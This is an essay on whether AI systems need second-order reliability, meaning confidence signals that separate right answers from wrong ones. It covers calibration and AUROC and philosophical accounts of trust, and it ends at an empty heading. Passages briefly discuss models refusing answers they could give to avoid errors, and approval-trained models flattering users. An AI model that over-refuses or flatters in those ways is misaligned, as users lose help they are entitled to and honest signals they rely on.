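# Being reliable about one's own reliability: a separate requirement for trustworthy AI

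## What it means to be reliable about one's own reliability

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers questions gets some of them wrong. Most current systems can also indicate how likely an answer is to be right, by giving a percentage, using a phrase such as "I'm not certain", or refusing to answer. How well a system does this is a separate question from how well it answers. Machine-learning researchers study this ability under the heading of uncertainty. Psychologists study it in people and call it metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Philosophers encounter the issue when they ask what makes someone trustworthy.

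In an invented example, three models each answer 100 questions and give a confidence for every answer. Model A gets 75 right and gives every answer 75%. Model B also gets 75 right, but it gives 95% to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 45% to the other 40, of which 18 are right. Model C gets 90 right and gives every answer 99%.

Suppose a user checks every answer that comes with less than 90% confidence and accepts the rest. With B, she checks 40 answers, catches 22 errors and misses 3. With C, she checks none and misses 10 errors. With A, she has to check all 100 answers, as she might have done if A had given no confidence levels. If she has time to check only 40, A's confidence levels don't help her choose which ones. If she picks at random, she can expect to find 10 of A's 25 errors and miss 15.

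C is still the better model for a user who never checks anything, since she gets 10 errors from C and 25 from B. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026), an audit of models that choose among listed options, expresses this kind of choice as a number of reviews per avoided error. A user who does check has 40 more reviews to do with B than with C and gets 7 fewer errors, which is about 5.7 reviews per avoided error. B is better for her if an unnoticed error would be worse than doing that many reviews, as a wrong drug dose would be, and C is better if she is choosing films.

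C has the higher first-order reliability, which is how often a system gets its task right across all relevant situations, including ones it has not yet met. The 100 questions are only a sample of those situations. B has the higher second-order reliability, which is how well a system's signals about its own correctness distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Experimental psychologists have long made this distinction. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) separate a "type 1" task, such as deciding what is on a screen, from the "type 2" task of judging whether that decision was correct. They start from a table that counts how often right and wrong answers were given with high and low confidence. B gave high confidence to 57 of its 75 right answers (76%) and 3 of its 25 wrong ones (12%). A and C each have only one level of confidence, so the two rates cannot differ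 for either system.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers use two main measures of how confidence relates to correctness, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. A model that gives many answers with 75% confidence is calibrated at that level if three quarters of them are right. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share right, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A and B both score zero, the best possible result. C scores 0.09 because it gives answers with 99% confidence and 90% of them are right.

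A's perfect score should look suspicious because it is easy to reproduce. Any model can get it by learning its overall success rate and reporting that number as its confidence in every answer, like a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error but gives right and wrong answers identical scores. Brom and Weigang describe calibration as a property of groups of predictions, but a user reading one answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be right.

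Discrimination is how well confidence separates individual right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this interpretation to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. In their example, one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal", and the chance that a diseased patient's scan got a more suspicious rating than a healthy patient's was 0.893. For AI models, right answers take the place of diseased patients, and confidence takes the place of suspicion.

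Model B's 75 right and 25 wrong answers make 1,875 pairs. In 57 × 22 = 1,254 of them, the right answer has 95% and the wrong one 45%. In another 57 × 3 + 18 × 22 = 567, the two tie, and each tie counts as half. The total is 1,254 + 283.5 = 1,537.5, and dividing by 1,875 gives 0.82. For A and C every pair is a tie, so both get exactly 0.5.

| Model | Share right | Calibration error | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC |
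|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.5 |

The table includes the Brier score because many evaluations use it. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. C has the best Brier score of the three, although its confidence does not help find any of its errors. The score depends on how often a model is right as well as on how well its confidence tracks whether it is right, so a good score alone does not establish second-order reliability.

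Discrimination without calibration is also possible. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. The AUROC is a perfect 1, yet a user who checks only responses below 90% would check nothing and miss every error. This fault is easier to repair than a lack of discrimination. Once the user learns that "99%" from this source means "wrong", she can identify every error, whereas no relabelling of A's numbers could tell her which 25 answers are bad. Discrimination is therefore closer to second-order reliability than calibration is, but calibration lets a newcomer interpret the confidence scores without first keeping a long record of them.

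Current models differ on both measures, and some are much like B or C. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested several decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing a reply. One of them, Jev 1.13, gave at least 90% to 877 of its 1,273 answers, and 15 of those (1.7%) were wrong. Another, Solar Decide, gave at least 90% to 1,017 answers, and 110 of those (nearly 11%) were wrong. A hospital that accepted every answer given at least 90% without review would accept about seven times as many errors with Solar Decide as with Jev 1.13.

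Chat models show a similar spread when researchers ask them to state their confidence as a number. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put almost all its answers in the 90–100% band, as C does. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. In the audit's "clean" condition, it put 97 answers in the top band, of which about 95% were right, and 20 answers in the 80s, of which only 65% were right. Its answers in the lower band were less accurate, as they should be, but its stated confidence there averaged 86%, which was still too high. The sample of 20 answers is also small.

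Two models can also be about equally well calibrated but differ in discrimination, which a comparison of calibration alone would miss. On a set of difficult diagnostic questions in *Jev in Medicine* (2026), Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had calibration errors of 0.105 and 0.084, a difference that chance could explain, but their AUROCs of 0.645 and 0.768 were too far apart to be explained by chance.

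Jev's AUROC was 0.901 on the first set of medical questions and 0.645 on this one. A model's second-order reliability varies between tasks, and the tasks themselves may be part of the reason. Fleming and Lau point out that the same person appears better at judging her own answers when the task is easy. If a yes-or-no task is so hard that she can only guess at random, she will be right half the time by luck and cannot tell which guesses are right, however well she knows herself.

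Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, which expresses the quality of the confidence ratings in the same units as performance on the task (d′). The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1 when confidence makes full use of the information behind the answers. Servajean and Servajean measured this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice language tasks, and it was below 1 for every model on every task. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which AUROC and the meta-d′ ratio ranked the same models in opposite orders. AUROC is safest for comparing models that do equally well on the same questions, as A and B do.

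### Declining to answer

A model can also act on its doubt by abstaining, or declining to answer, which is a confidence signal with only two values. Liu and colleagues describe how a clinical system may need to reply "I don't know" and pass the case to a clinician because the evidence conflicts, a key fact about the patient is missing, or the question lies outside its scope.

The theory goes back to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Brom and Weigang give a version for software that either acts on a model's answer or passes the case to a person. If a wrong action costs e, a review costs r, and the model's confidence is calibrated, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to accept an answer only when confidence exceeds 1 − r/e. The 90% rule in the example is therefore right for a user who considers an error as bad as ten checks. With B, she has 40 checks and 3 errors, equivalent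 to 70 checks. With C, she has 10 errors, equivalent to 100 checks, which is no better than checking every answer by hand. C is more accurate than B but worse for her here, and she can't tell this from its stated confidence of 99%.

Abstaining can also remove right answers. If B declined to answer wherever it now puts "45%", its error rate among the answers it gave would fall from 25% to 5%, better than C's. But along with 22 wrong answers, it would withhold 18 right ones, nearly a quarter of all its right answers. A model that refuses every question makes no errors, so an error rate means little without the number of answers the model withheld.

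A model that withholds doubtful answers to reduce its errors also loses some right answers, and how many it loses depends on how well its confidence separates right from wrong. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that also starts from a 25% error rate. When its AUROC, which measures this separation, was 0.71, reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. The loss was about 28% at 0.85 and became negligible only from 0.95 upward. In the published results they reviewed on factual questions, most AUROCs were between 0.70 and 0.85, and they conjecture that models may be unable to separate right answers from wrong ones much better than that.

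Some of the results behind that range come from models as old as GPT-4, and the conjecture is less certain than the arithmetic. Brom and Weigang measured AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96 in current decision models. But those models pick from a short list of options rather than recalling an obscure fact unaided, so the higher figures do not refute the conjecture.

A model can avoid the loss by giving the answer along with its confidence. B does this in the original example. A user who sees "45%" can check the answer, treat it as a lead or ignore it, and she still gets the 18 right answers. Whether this is more useful to her than a refusal depends on whether she takes the figure into account.

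### Trust and reliance

So far the user has only relied on the models. Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform, and people rely on chairs, weather and train timetables. Most philosophers reserve "trust" for something more. The usual starting point is Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which argues that someone who trusts other people depends on their good will toward her, while someone who merely relies on them may be counting on their habits, fear or self-interest.

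Baier's best-known illustration concerns Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them, whereas people who trust can be betrayed. In another of her cases, someone has poisoned food in a local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go may stop trusting other people but still rely on them, and keep buying there because they count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off and on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits.

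This contrast is a large part of why many philosophers hold that trustworthiness is more than reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he expects legal trouble otherwise. The women can predict his behaviour and plan around it. Many would still deny that he is trustworthy, because women who know his reason would have grounds to feel disappointed, but not betrayed, if he stopped. His defect could partly be described as a hidden unreliability that would show if the law changed, since first-order reliability covers situations that have not yet arisen. But that description leaves out what the women would resent about him even if the law never changed.

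Philosophers who agree that trust requires more than reliance disagree about what else it requires. Baier says good will, while Katherine Hawley says commitment. In Hawley's example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells, a colleague always brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague, who has promised nothing. If the two come to an understanding about eating together, the colleague owes an apology for a day without lunch, whereas a shelf that collapses under a vase never owes one.

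Others disagree. Russell Hardin thinks it is enough for trust that the other person has an interest in continuing the relationship. Paul Faulkner allows for a "predictive" kind of trust, which means relying on someone or something and believing that they will do what you rely on them to do. Such trust can be disappointed but not betrayed. In Faulkner's broader sense, a person could trust Model B or even an alarm clock.

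By Baier's standard, a user who acts on one of B's 3 unmarked errors has grounds only for disappointment, because neither B's "95%" nor its "45%" expresses good will toward her. Second-order reliability does not turn reliance into trust, but it does help a person rely on a system well by showing where to stop relying on it.

People also ordinarily trust one another to be reliable about their own reliability. Baier writes that when we ask strangers for directions in foreign cities, we trust them to direct us properly or "to tell us so if they do not know". A stranger who invents a route to avoid looking ignorant fails the traveller in a way that one who admits ignorance does not.

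### The question and the competing views

Is second-order reliability a separate requirement for trustworthiness, or a convenience that enough first-order reliability would make redundant? And can AI systems meet it? The practical question underlying both is what evidence would justify relying on a model when it signals that it is, or is not, sure.

The philosopher Karen Jones holds that knowing one's limits is part of being trustworthy, and calls a person richly trustworthy if she also signals correctly what others can and cannot count on her for. Other philosophers think it is inappropriate to talk about machines' motives. Some of them count a system as trustworthy when it does what its function obliges it to do, while others would stop using the word "trustworthy" for AI and ask only for reliability.

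A further dispute is whether a model's "I'm not sure" is testimony, which a user may believe on the speaker's word, or something closer to a thermometer reading. Yona and colleagues want those words to match the model's internal confidence, meaning how strongly it favours one answer over others, whether or not that answer is true. They call this faithful uncertainty.

Sceptics reply that a model's reports about itself are weak evidence of anything inside it. Liu and colleagues describe one version of this doubt, that apparent self-assessment in language models is a by-product of copying patterns in their training data. Another objection is that judging one's own answers is just one more task to get right, so it is part of being reliable and not a separate requirement.

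## The view that knowing one's limits is part of being trustworthy

Karen Jones defended this view in "Trustworthiness" (*Ethics*, 2012). She argues that people need more from one another than reliability, and that they also need each person to know, and show, what others can count on her for. The argument below follows her draft of the article, *From Trust to Trustworthiness*.

### Why people need more than reliability

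Jones begins by asking what the word "trustworthy" is for, since "reliable" already applies to people, animals and machines. A second word is worth having only if it helps to explain how people behave or to encourage some way of behaving.

She then points out that human beings are finite, social and able to reflect. Because they are finite, they depend on one another for things they cannot do alone, and risk being let down. Rivers also pose a risk, but a river cannot foresee what anyone will do, so people can only build embankments and canals against it. A dog can foresee what another dog will do, and it changes its behaviour when the other dog shows that it is about to attack or wants to play. People can also consider, while deciding what to do, that someone else has made a plan that relies on them to do a certain thing.

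Suppose Maria accepts a job interview across town because her neighbour Tom has said he can drive her. In Jones's terms, she is counting on him, because her plan includes an expectation that will leave her worse off if it is false. Tom can see this and treat it as a reason to turn up, and Maria can count on him to do so. Share traders, by contrast, each try to predict what the others will do, knowing that the others are predicting too, but none of them holds on to shares because another trader depends on it.

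Jones thinks we need the word "trustworthy" for people who respond as Tom does. One of her opponents, the social scientist Diego Gambetta, calls a person trustworthy if he is likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, to make cooperating with him worthwhile. He could qualify out of fear, habit, vanity or kindness. Jones objects that people who qualify for such different reasons have nothing in common except how they will probably act. She concludes that calling them all "trustworthy" explains nothing, and that there is no general way to encourage more people to be like them.

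This objection is weaker for machines. Engineers can make machines more reliable by general methods, such as testing them and building in spare parts, that don't require the machine to have a motive. Jones's argument also starts from facts about human beings, and she says that the core uses of "trust" and "trustworthiness" concern fellow humans. Her argument gives people a good reason to want more than reliability from one another. Whether they should want more than reliability from software depends partly on whether software can do what Tom does.

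### Responding to someone who is counting on you

Jones calls the first part of her account basic trustworthiness, a relation between two people and a domain. Tom is trustworthy with respect to Maria in the matter of lifts if, and only if, he is competent in that domain and would take the fact that she is counting on him as a compelling reason to do what she is counting on him to do. The draft requires only a compelling reason "for action", which Tom might satisfy with an apology. The published definition, which Alfano and Huijts quote in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, requires a compelling reason "for acting as counted on".

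A compelling reason can still lose to a stronger one. If Tom stops to help an injured cyclist and Maria misses her interview as a result, she has no grounds to think him untrustworthy. To be trustworthy, Tom also has to notice when Maria is counting on him, and roughly for what. Jones says some people get this wrong by being too quick to think that others need them, and become meddlesome, while others never realise that anyone was expecting anything of them.

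Jones had earlier held that trustworthy people act from goodwill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she gave this up because goodwill is too narrow if it means friendly feeling, and covers almost any positive motive if it is understood more widely. Her later account separates the reason a person acts on from what leads that person to recognise it. She adapts an example from Michael Bratman in which a college admissions committee agrees to give weight to an applicant's family ties to the college. One member agrees because this brings in donations, another because she thinks the college owes it to former students, and a third because the committee needs a shared set of reasons. All three then treat family ties as a reason. Similarly, a friend may respond to Maria's need out of affection and a doctor out of conscientiousness.

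Fear works differently. If Tom were afraid of Maria, he would follow her expectations closely. But on an occasion when he knew she could not punish him, her need would no longer move him, even though he still feared her in general. He would care about her expectations only as a guide to what she might punish.

Jones makes the same argument about self-interest, which Russell Hardin thinks can be enough for trustworthiness. She uses Hardin's own example, from *The Brothers Karamazov*. The merchant Trifonov and an army officer use army funds to make money together. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement. Until then, self-interest had led him to behave just as a trustworthy partner would.

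Not everyone would exclude these motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Margaret Urban Walker counts people as trustworthy if they act as they should, even if they do so partly from fear of a penalty. Jones's tests also require a case in which the fear or the profit is gone. Someone dealing with Trifonov in a good year has no such case, so she may not be able to tell from a long record of good behaviour which kind of partner she has.

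### Showing what one can and cannot do

A person can have basic trustworthiness without anyone knowing it. Tom might be a good driver who would gladly take Maria, but she pays for a taxi because she doesn't know she could ask him. According to Alfano and Huijts, people who need help then have to guess whom to trust or manage alone, and the trustworthy person misses the credit and respect that come with being useful.

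Jones therefore adds what she calls rich trustworthiness. Her published definition has two conditions. First, Tom must be willing and able to signal reliably to Maria the domains in which he both is competent and would treat her counting on him as a compelling reason to act. Second, there must be at least some domains in which he will respond to her dependence in this way. Without the second condition, someone could qualify by truthfully telling everyone never to count on him, much as the model that refuses every question makes no errors.

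Tom cannot signal his abilities correctly unless he knows them. Jones concludes that rich trustworthiness requires competence in assessing one's own competence as well as competence in the domain. She counts mistakes in both directions as failures, so a person should neither signal abilities she lacks nor "hide [her] light under a bushel". Tom fails if he offers to drive at night although he sees badly in the dark. He also fails if he lets Maria take the taxi because he wrongly thinks he is a poor driver.

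On this view, admitting a limit can itself be trustworthy. When someone counts on a richly trustworthy person for something she cannot do, she tells them their trust is misplaced and invites them to withdraw it. Jones considers the suggestion that someone who has properly monitored and signalled her abilities has been trustworthy even in a domain where nobody should rely on her. Baier's stranger who says he doesn't know the way would be an example.

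Saying "trust me" is a poor signal because it reassures only people who already trust the speaker. Jones wants people to show through their actions what others can count on them for. People also send signals without meaning to. A white coat suggests medical training whether or not the wearer claims any, so a hospital visitor who has borrowed one should say it is borrowed if a patient asks him for advice. For Jones, signalling well includes knowing what other people will take as a signal and when to correct the impression they already have.

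### Promising no more than one can do

Hawley (2019), in *How to be trustworthy*, reaches a similar requirement from a different starting point. For her, trustworthiness is avoiding unfulfilled commitments, either by doing what one has committed to or by not committing to what one cannot do. In *Obstacles to Being Trustworthy*, a chapter of the book, she says that this takes control over which new commitments one makes, insight into one's competences, insight into the commitments one already has, and control over one's actions. Tom lacks insight into his competences if he promises Maria a lift in a car he cannot drive, and into his commitments if he has forgotten that he promised his sister a lift at the same hour.

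In a short essay on her work in *Featured Philosop-her*, Hawley (2015) describes a "grandly overconfident person" who may be very nice but lets people down because he overestimates his skills. She calls him untrustworthy, and says the same of well-meaning people who overestimate how much they know. Her chapter *Telling* explains why this applies to speech. On her account, to assert something is to promise to speak the truth about it, and a speaker who is sincere or has done her best may still break that promise. Speakers who cannot distinguish what they know from what they only think they know will break it often.

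Jones starts from the needs of the person who depends on others and has to find out whom to count on, while Hawley starts from the person making a commitment, who has to know whether she can keep it. The difference matters most when someone hides what she can do. Hawley thinks it is a vice to be over-cautious, for example by offering only to "try" to meet a deadline or never volunteering information in case it is wrong. On her account, over-cautious people can still be trustworthy, because they leave few commitments unfulfilled. But her chapter *Trustworthiness* says that work and friendship bring commitments to take on further commitments, so a family doctor who refused every patient would presumably break one. Jones counts hiding one's competence as a failure of rich trustworthiness even if one has never promised to use it.

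The two accounts also seem to differ about a person with no limits. If Tom could do everything he said he would do, he could keep every commitment without first judging his abilities. Maria would still need to know that she could ask him. Jones's argument therefore better supports treating signalling as a separate requirement, since it holds even for someone whose competence is perfect. Hawley's argument depends only on competence having limits, as it does in people and in every current AI model.

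Hawley's account of trustworthiness also leaves out motives, which matters for AI. Lewendon-Evans, reviewing her book *How To Be Trustworthy*, quotes her example of an honourable person who campaigns to have someone imprisoned for terrible crimes he did commit. The criminal knows she wishes him ill, but has no reason to distrust her, because her campaign is honest. A person who lies and cheats to get what she wants deserves distrust even if she wishes nobody ill. An AI system would therefore not need to care about anyone to be trustworthy in Hawley's sense. It would need to have commitments, but whether software can have them, or only its maker can, is no easier to settle than whether software can care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hawley holds that a commitment can be implicit, unwelcome, or part of a role. That makes it easier to say that a medical chatbot has one, but the encyclopedia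 also points out that such a commitment may be a poor guide to what its holder will do.

A case from Andrew Kirton, which the encyclopedia retells, counts against Hawley's account. After a navy ship sank, an enlisted man in the water trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while men like him were struggling. The rescuers followed their orders and he felt betrayed, although he had trusted them to break a commitment. Jones can explain the man's sense of betrayal more easily, because he was counting on the rescuers to respond to his need.

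### What each part would require of an AI system

Jones's first component is competence in a domain, which for an AI system is first-order reliability. The limits of a domain are hard to identify. A user who has seen a model do well on medical exam questions may assume its domain is medicine, even though the model does much worse on hard diagnoses. Jones adds that people often count on one another for help with a loosely defined project rather than a single act. Someone who asks a model about a drug's side effects may want to know whether to stop taking the drug, and competence would include recognizing this.

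Self-assessment corresponds to second-order reliability, but Jones describes it more coarsely than machine-learning researchers do. Her richly trustworthy person signals the domains in which others can rely on her. Jones prefers domains to single actions because she thinks trustworthiness has some breadth. If the domain is "general questions", Model A's constant 75% describes its competence exactly, but its user needs a signal about each answer. Jones's account covers such signals only if a domain can be as small as one question. Hawley's account fits the case better because it treats each assertion as carrying its own promise, so the speaker has to decide each time whether she can keep it.

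Jones's point about failures in both directions does apply to single answers. Model C overclaims when it gives 99% confidence to its 10 wrong answers. Model B would hide its competence if it refused every question it now answers with 45% confidence, because it gets nearly half of them right. A developer that rewarded its model only for avoiding errors would encourage such refusals.

The model may not have to assess its reliability alone. Jones says that friends and certification boards can help people see their own strengths and weaknesses. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), treat an AI system as spread across an institution rather than as a standalone program. On that view, a hospital could test a model and tell its doctors which specialties to use it for. But the hospital cannot assess every new answer before a doctor reads it, so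 the model, or software attached to it, still has to indicate how reliable each answer is.

If a model's answers are always wrong when it claims 99% confidence, a user who has learned this can interpret the figure correctly, but a newcomer will be misled. Jones's definition concerns signals to a particular person, so the model could do well by that standard with the first user and badly with the second. Alfano and Huijts extend the definition to cover dealings with people in general, and they make it a matter of degree because nobody can be richly trustworthy towards everyone. A chat model that serves millions of strangers needs something like this wider definition.

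Such a model also has to correct impressions it gives unintentionally. Fluent, well-organised prose usually comes from people who have studied their subject, so readers may take it as a sign of competence when a model produces it. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2024), surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots pose a new problem for those strategies. Ending a confident paragraph with a percentage for how likely it is to be correct may do little to change the impression readers have already formed.

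Alfano and Huijts suggest two further ways to signal trustworthiness: showing others one's reasoning, and getting an endorsement from someone they already trust. A model can display its reasoning, but this helps only if the displayed reasoning produced the answer.

Jones's remaining component is responsiveness to the fact that someone is counting on you. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) divides her account into competence, knowledge of a person's reliance, and whether that knowledge has the right sort of effect on reasoning about what to do. It suggests that observers might be able to detect all three. Knowledge of reliance looks easier to detect than its effect on reasoning, since a user can write that she will give her child the recommended dose tonight. A tester could remove that sentence and see whether the model becomes less careful. If it does, the sentence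 had an effect, but the test cannot show that the model treated her reliance as a reason, since Maria's wishes would also affect Tom if he were afraid of her.

Trustworthiness also depends on whose reliance counts. Jones describes a liberation army's spy who has infiltrated a genocidal enemy. Both sides are counting on him, and he can be trustworthy to one only by letting the other down. A shop's chatbot can be in a milder version of this position if the customer is counting on it for a fair comparison and the shop is counting on it for a sale, so calling it trustworthy would not specify to whom.

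### The objection that a model responds to nobody's need

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that it is inappropriate to trust AI systems in the way people trust one another, because these systems have no goodwill towards us and no motivation to act in our interests. The paper relies on Jones's 1996 account of trust, which included a goodwill requirement that she later dropped. A different form of the objection still applies to her later account. On that account, Maria's dependence has to be part of Tom's justification for what he does. Jones lists indifference among the states that prevent this, and a system that cares about nothing would be at best indifferent.

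Her view does not exclude artificial systems in principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as writing in 1996 that machinery can only be relied on, but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". So the dispute is about whether a given system is the right kind of agent, which good behaviour does not settle. A model trained on users' approval might attend closely to what users need because meeting their needs usually wins approval. Trifonov attended to his officer in much the same way. The motive would show in cases where the user would approve of a flattering answer but needs an unwelcome one.

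One reply to the objection is that self-assessment and signalling do not depend on this motive. Model B distinguishes most of its right answers from its wrong ones, and its user can act on the difference whether or not B cares about her. *Relativistic Conceptions of Trustworthiness* (2021) bases trustworthiness on expectations, in an account explicitly meant to cover AI. On this account, anyone who cannot do what others expect should avoid being bound by the expectation or try to change it. A model that gives an answer 45% confidence is changing its user's expectation in this sense.

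The reply is right about those two abilities, but they are not enough for rich trustworthiness. Jones's definition also requires that the system would respond to the user's dependence in some domains, and it covers signals about willingness as well as competence. If a chat model tells Maria that it really cares how her interview goes, but has no such concern, it is overclaiming, however accurate its percentages are. It would signal better by leaving the sentence out. Purves and colleagues try to replace the missing motive with responsiveness to the morally important facts of the decision. They require a trustworthy system to have this responsiveness, to be competent, and to give public evidence of both. They limit this to systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm, so it would not cover a chatbot that answers Maria's questions about trains.

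A system that can only assess and signal its competence leaves its user less protected. Jones uses the example of Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his walks. She thinks that if Kant had known this, he would probably have been obliging enough to keep to his hours for their sake. He might also have warned them before changing his route. Because he didn't know, his walks showed only regularity. Someone who checks every answer to which B assigns less than 90% confidence is in the neighbours' position. If an update changes how often B is right when it says "95%", B has no concern for her that would lead it to warn her. She has to hope that the developer will, or keep her own record of B's accuracy.

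She may also lose help in situations that nobody foresaw. Shemmer (2025), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, imagines that Limor asks Deedee to deliver a package to a family called the Clarkes. They may have moved to another house or to Dubai, or a trembling child may open the door and say that her parents never came home. Limor cannot give instructions for every possibility. Even "bring it back to me" would be a bad rule if Deedee found a bomb attached to the package and had just enough time to get it to Limor. Shemmer proposes, roughly, that Deedee should do what Limor would have wanted, given Limor's aim, if Limor had foreseen the situation.

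Accurate confidence does not replace this kind of judgement. Maria might mention that her interview falls on a public holiday and then ask a model for the weekday train times. It could give her the right weekday times with the right confidence, and she would still miss the interview because the trains run on a different timetable that day. Developers can train models to notice such things, so this failure is partly a lack of first-order reliability, which better training could correct without giving the model any motive.

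Jones's richly trustworthy person is both able and willing to signal her limits, and her willingness gives others some reason to expect that she will keep doing so when she could gain by overclaiming. The largest loss with a model that lacks this willingness is that it gives its user no such reason. The user has to judge the model's "95%" by how often answers with that figure have been right, on similar questions and under conditions that rewarded the model for sounding sure.

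## Two views on which AI needs no motives

A model that cares about nobody might still give its users most of what they need. Philosophers who think so disagree about whether to call it trustworthy. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the wider dispute between those who think trusting AI is impossible or undesirable and those who think it is possible and much needed.

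### Relying on AI without trusting it

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines that called for trust in AI technology itself, as well as in the people and organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, replies that nobody can trust the technology. He lists five parts of trusting someone to do something: confidence that they will do it, belief that they are competent, vulnerability to what they do, the possibility that their failure could count as betrayal, and their acting from the right motive, either goodwill or a commitment to the relationship.

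In Ryan's view, AI can satisfy the first three but not the other two. Goodwill requires being moved by the thought that someone is counting on you, and he thinks nothing can move a system that has no feelings. Commitment requires a party whom others can properly blame. Some accounts, such as Faulkner's account of "predictive" trust, leave out betrayal and motive and treat trust as a prediction. Ryan says this is only reliance.

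He borrows a case from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, and Johnny-Bot will not drive through a red light. Tavani would feel let down, but he admits it would be unfair to say the robot had betrayed him, since its programming left it no choice.

Ryan also worries that people who call a machine trustworthy will blame the machine when it fails. If a fault in a car's decision-making software causes a crash, he wants the manufacturer held responsible, however independently the car was driving. In his view, an eBay customer relies on the website and its recommendation software but trusts the company or the people who work there.

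Ryan limits his argument to AI built for specific tasks, because in 2020 he considered anything more general speculative. Current chat models write code, read contracts and answer medical questions, so they no longer fit that description well. But his reasons still apply to them, because doing more kinds of tasks does not by itself give a model feelings or make it a proper target of blame. He leaves open how a user should decide when to rely on a system.

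### Why a moral machine would not help its user

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, observe that the factors philosophers have added to reliability, such as goodwill, all involve a moral judgement about the trusted party. On their own account, to trust someone is to expect her to do the right thing for the right reasons. For example, a trustworthy data scientist makes sure that her data represent the whole population because this avoids bias. Reliability can even be a reason for distrust if someone reliably does the wrong thing.

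Dorsch and Deroy use the philosopher Allan Gibbard's account of norms to explain why AI lacks the moral factor. When two dogs meet on neutral ground, their emotions move them through a ritual that neither has decided to follow. People have such emotions too, but they can also ask whether a norm is a good one. According to Dorsch and Deroy, anything that neither feels a norm nor understands it is merely following rules. They argue that current AI cannot feel norms, because emotion requires a body that has to regulate itself to stay alive, and cannot understand them, because it cannot represent a norm as something that might be mistaken.

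Both claims are open to dispute. A chat model can produce a competent criticism of a norm, and philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to understanding the norm. But the main argument does not depend on either claim, because Dorsch and Deroy then suppose that a machine could have both abilities and ask what its user would gain.

Their case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use when someone phones to report suspected mistreatment. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score of up to 20 that predicts how likely child welfare services are to become involved with the family in the long term. Above a certain score, staff must investigate. Otherwise a screener decides, using the score as one piece of information. An inaccurate score may lead her to leave a child in danger or to investigate a family for no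 reason.

The screener needs to rely on the score when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. Dorsch and Deroy imagine replacing the tool with a person of perfect moral character. The screener would be no better at telling which scores were accurate, because a person can be good without knowing which facts predict abuse. Someone with no morals who had studied those facts could produce better scores. Emotions would not help much either. If the screener learned that a score of 15 came from fear rather than sadness, she would still have to find out what had caused the fear. Knowing which facts had raised the score would be more useful, and software can list those without feeling anything.

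Dorsch and Deroy do think trust is useful among people when someone has no record of reliability at a task. Someone might let their partner cut their hair although the partner has never cut anyone's hair before. The partner is a good person who will take care, and that is some reason to expect an acceptable haircut. Dorsch and Deroy argue that a system need not lack a record of reliability if engineers have trained it on cases with known outcomes, because the engineers can establish its reliability first.

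A conscientious person in the tool's place might also warn the screener about doubtful scores, as Jones's trustworthy person would. But that person would have to be able to tell which scores were doubtful, and software with the same ability could print the same warning. The screener would still need whoever controls the software to keep the warnings honest, and a supplier might sell more copies of a tool whose scores seemed more certain. In a footnote, Dorsch and Deroy distinguish vulnerability to someone's incompetence from vulnerability to their breaking ethical norms. Warnings on doubtful scores protect the screener from the tool's incompetence, but she has to rely on people and institutions, as Ryan recommends, for protection against the supplier.

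### Whether reliability requires self-monitoring

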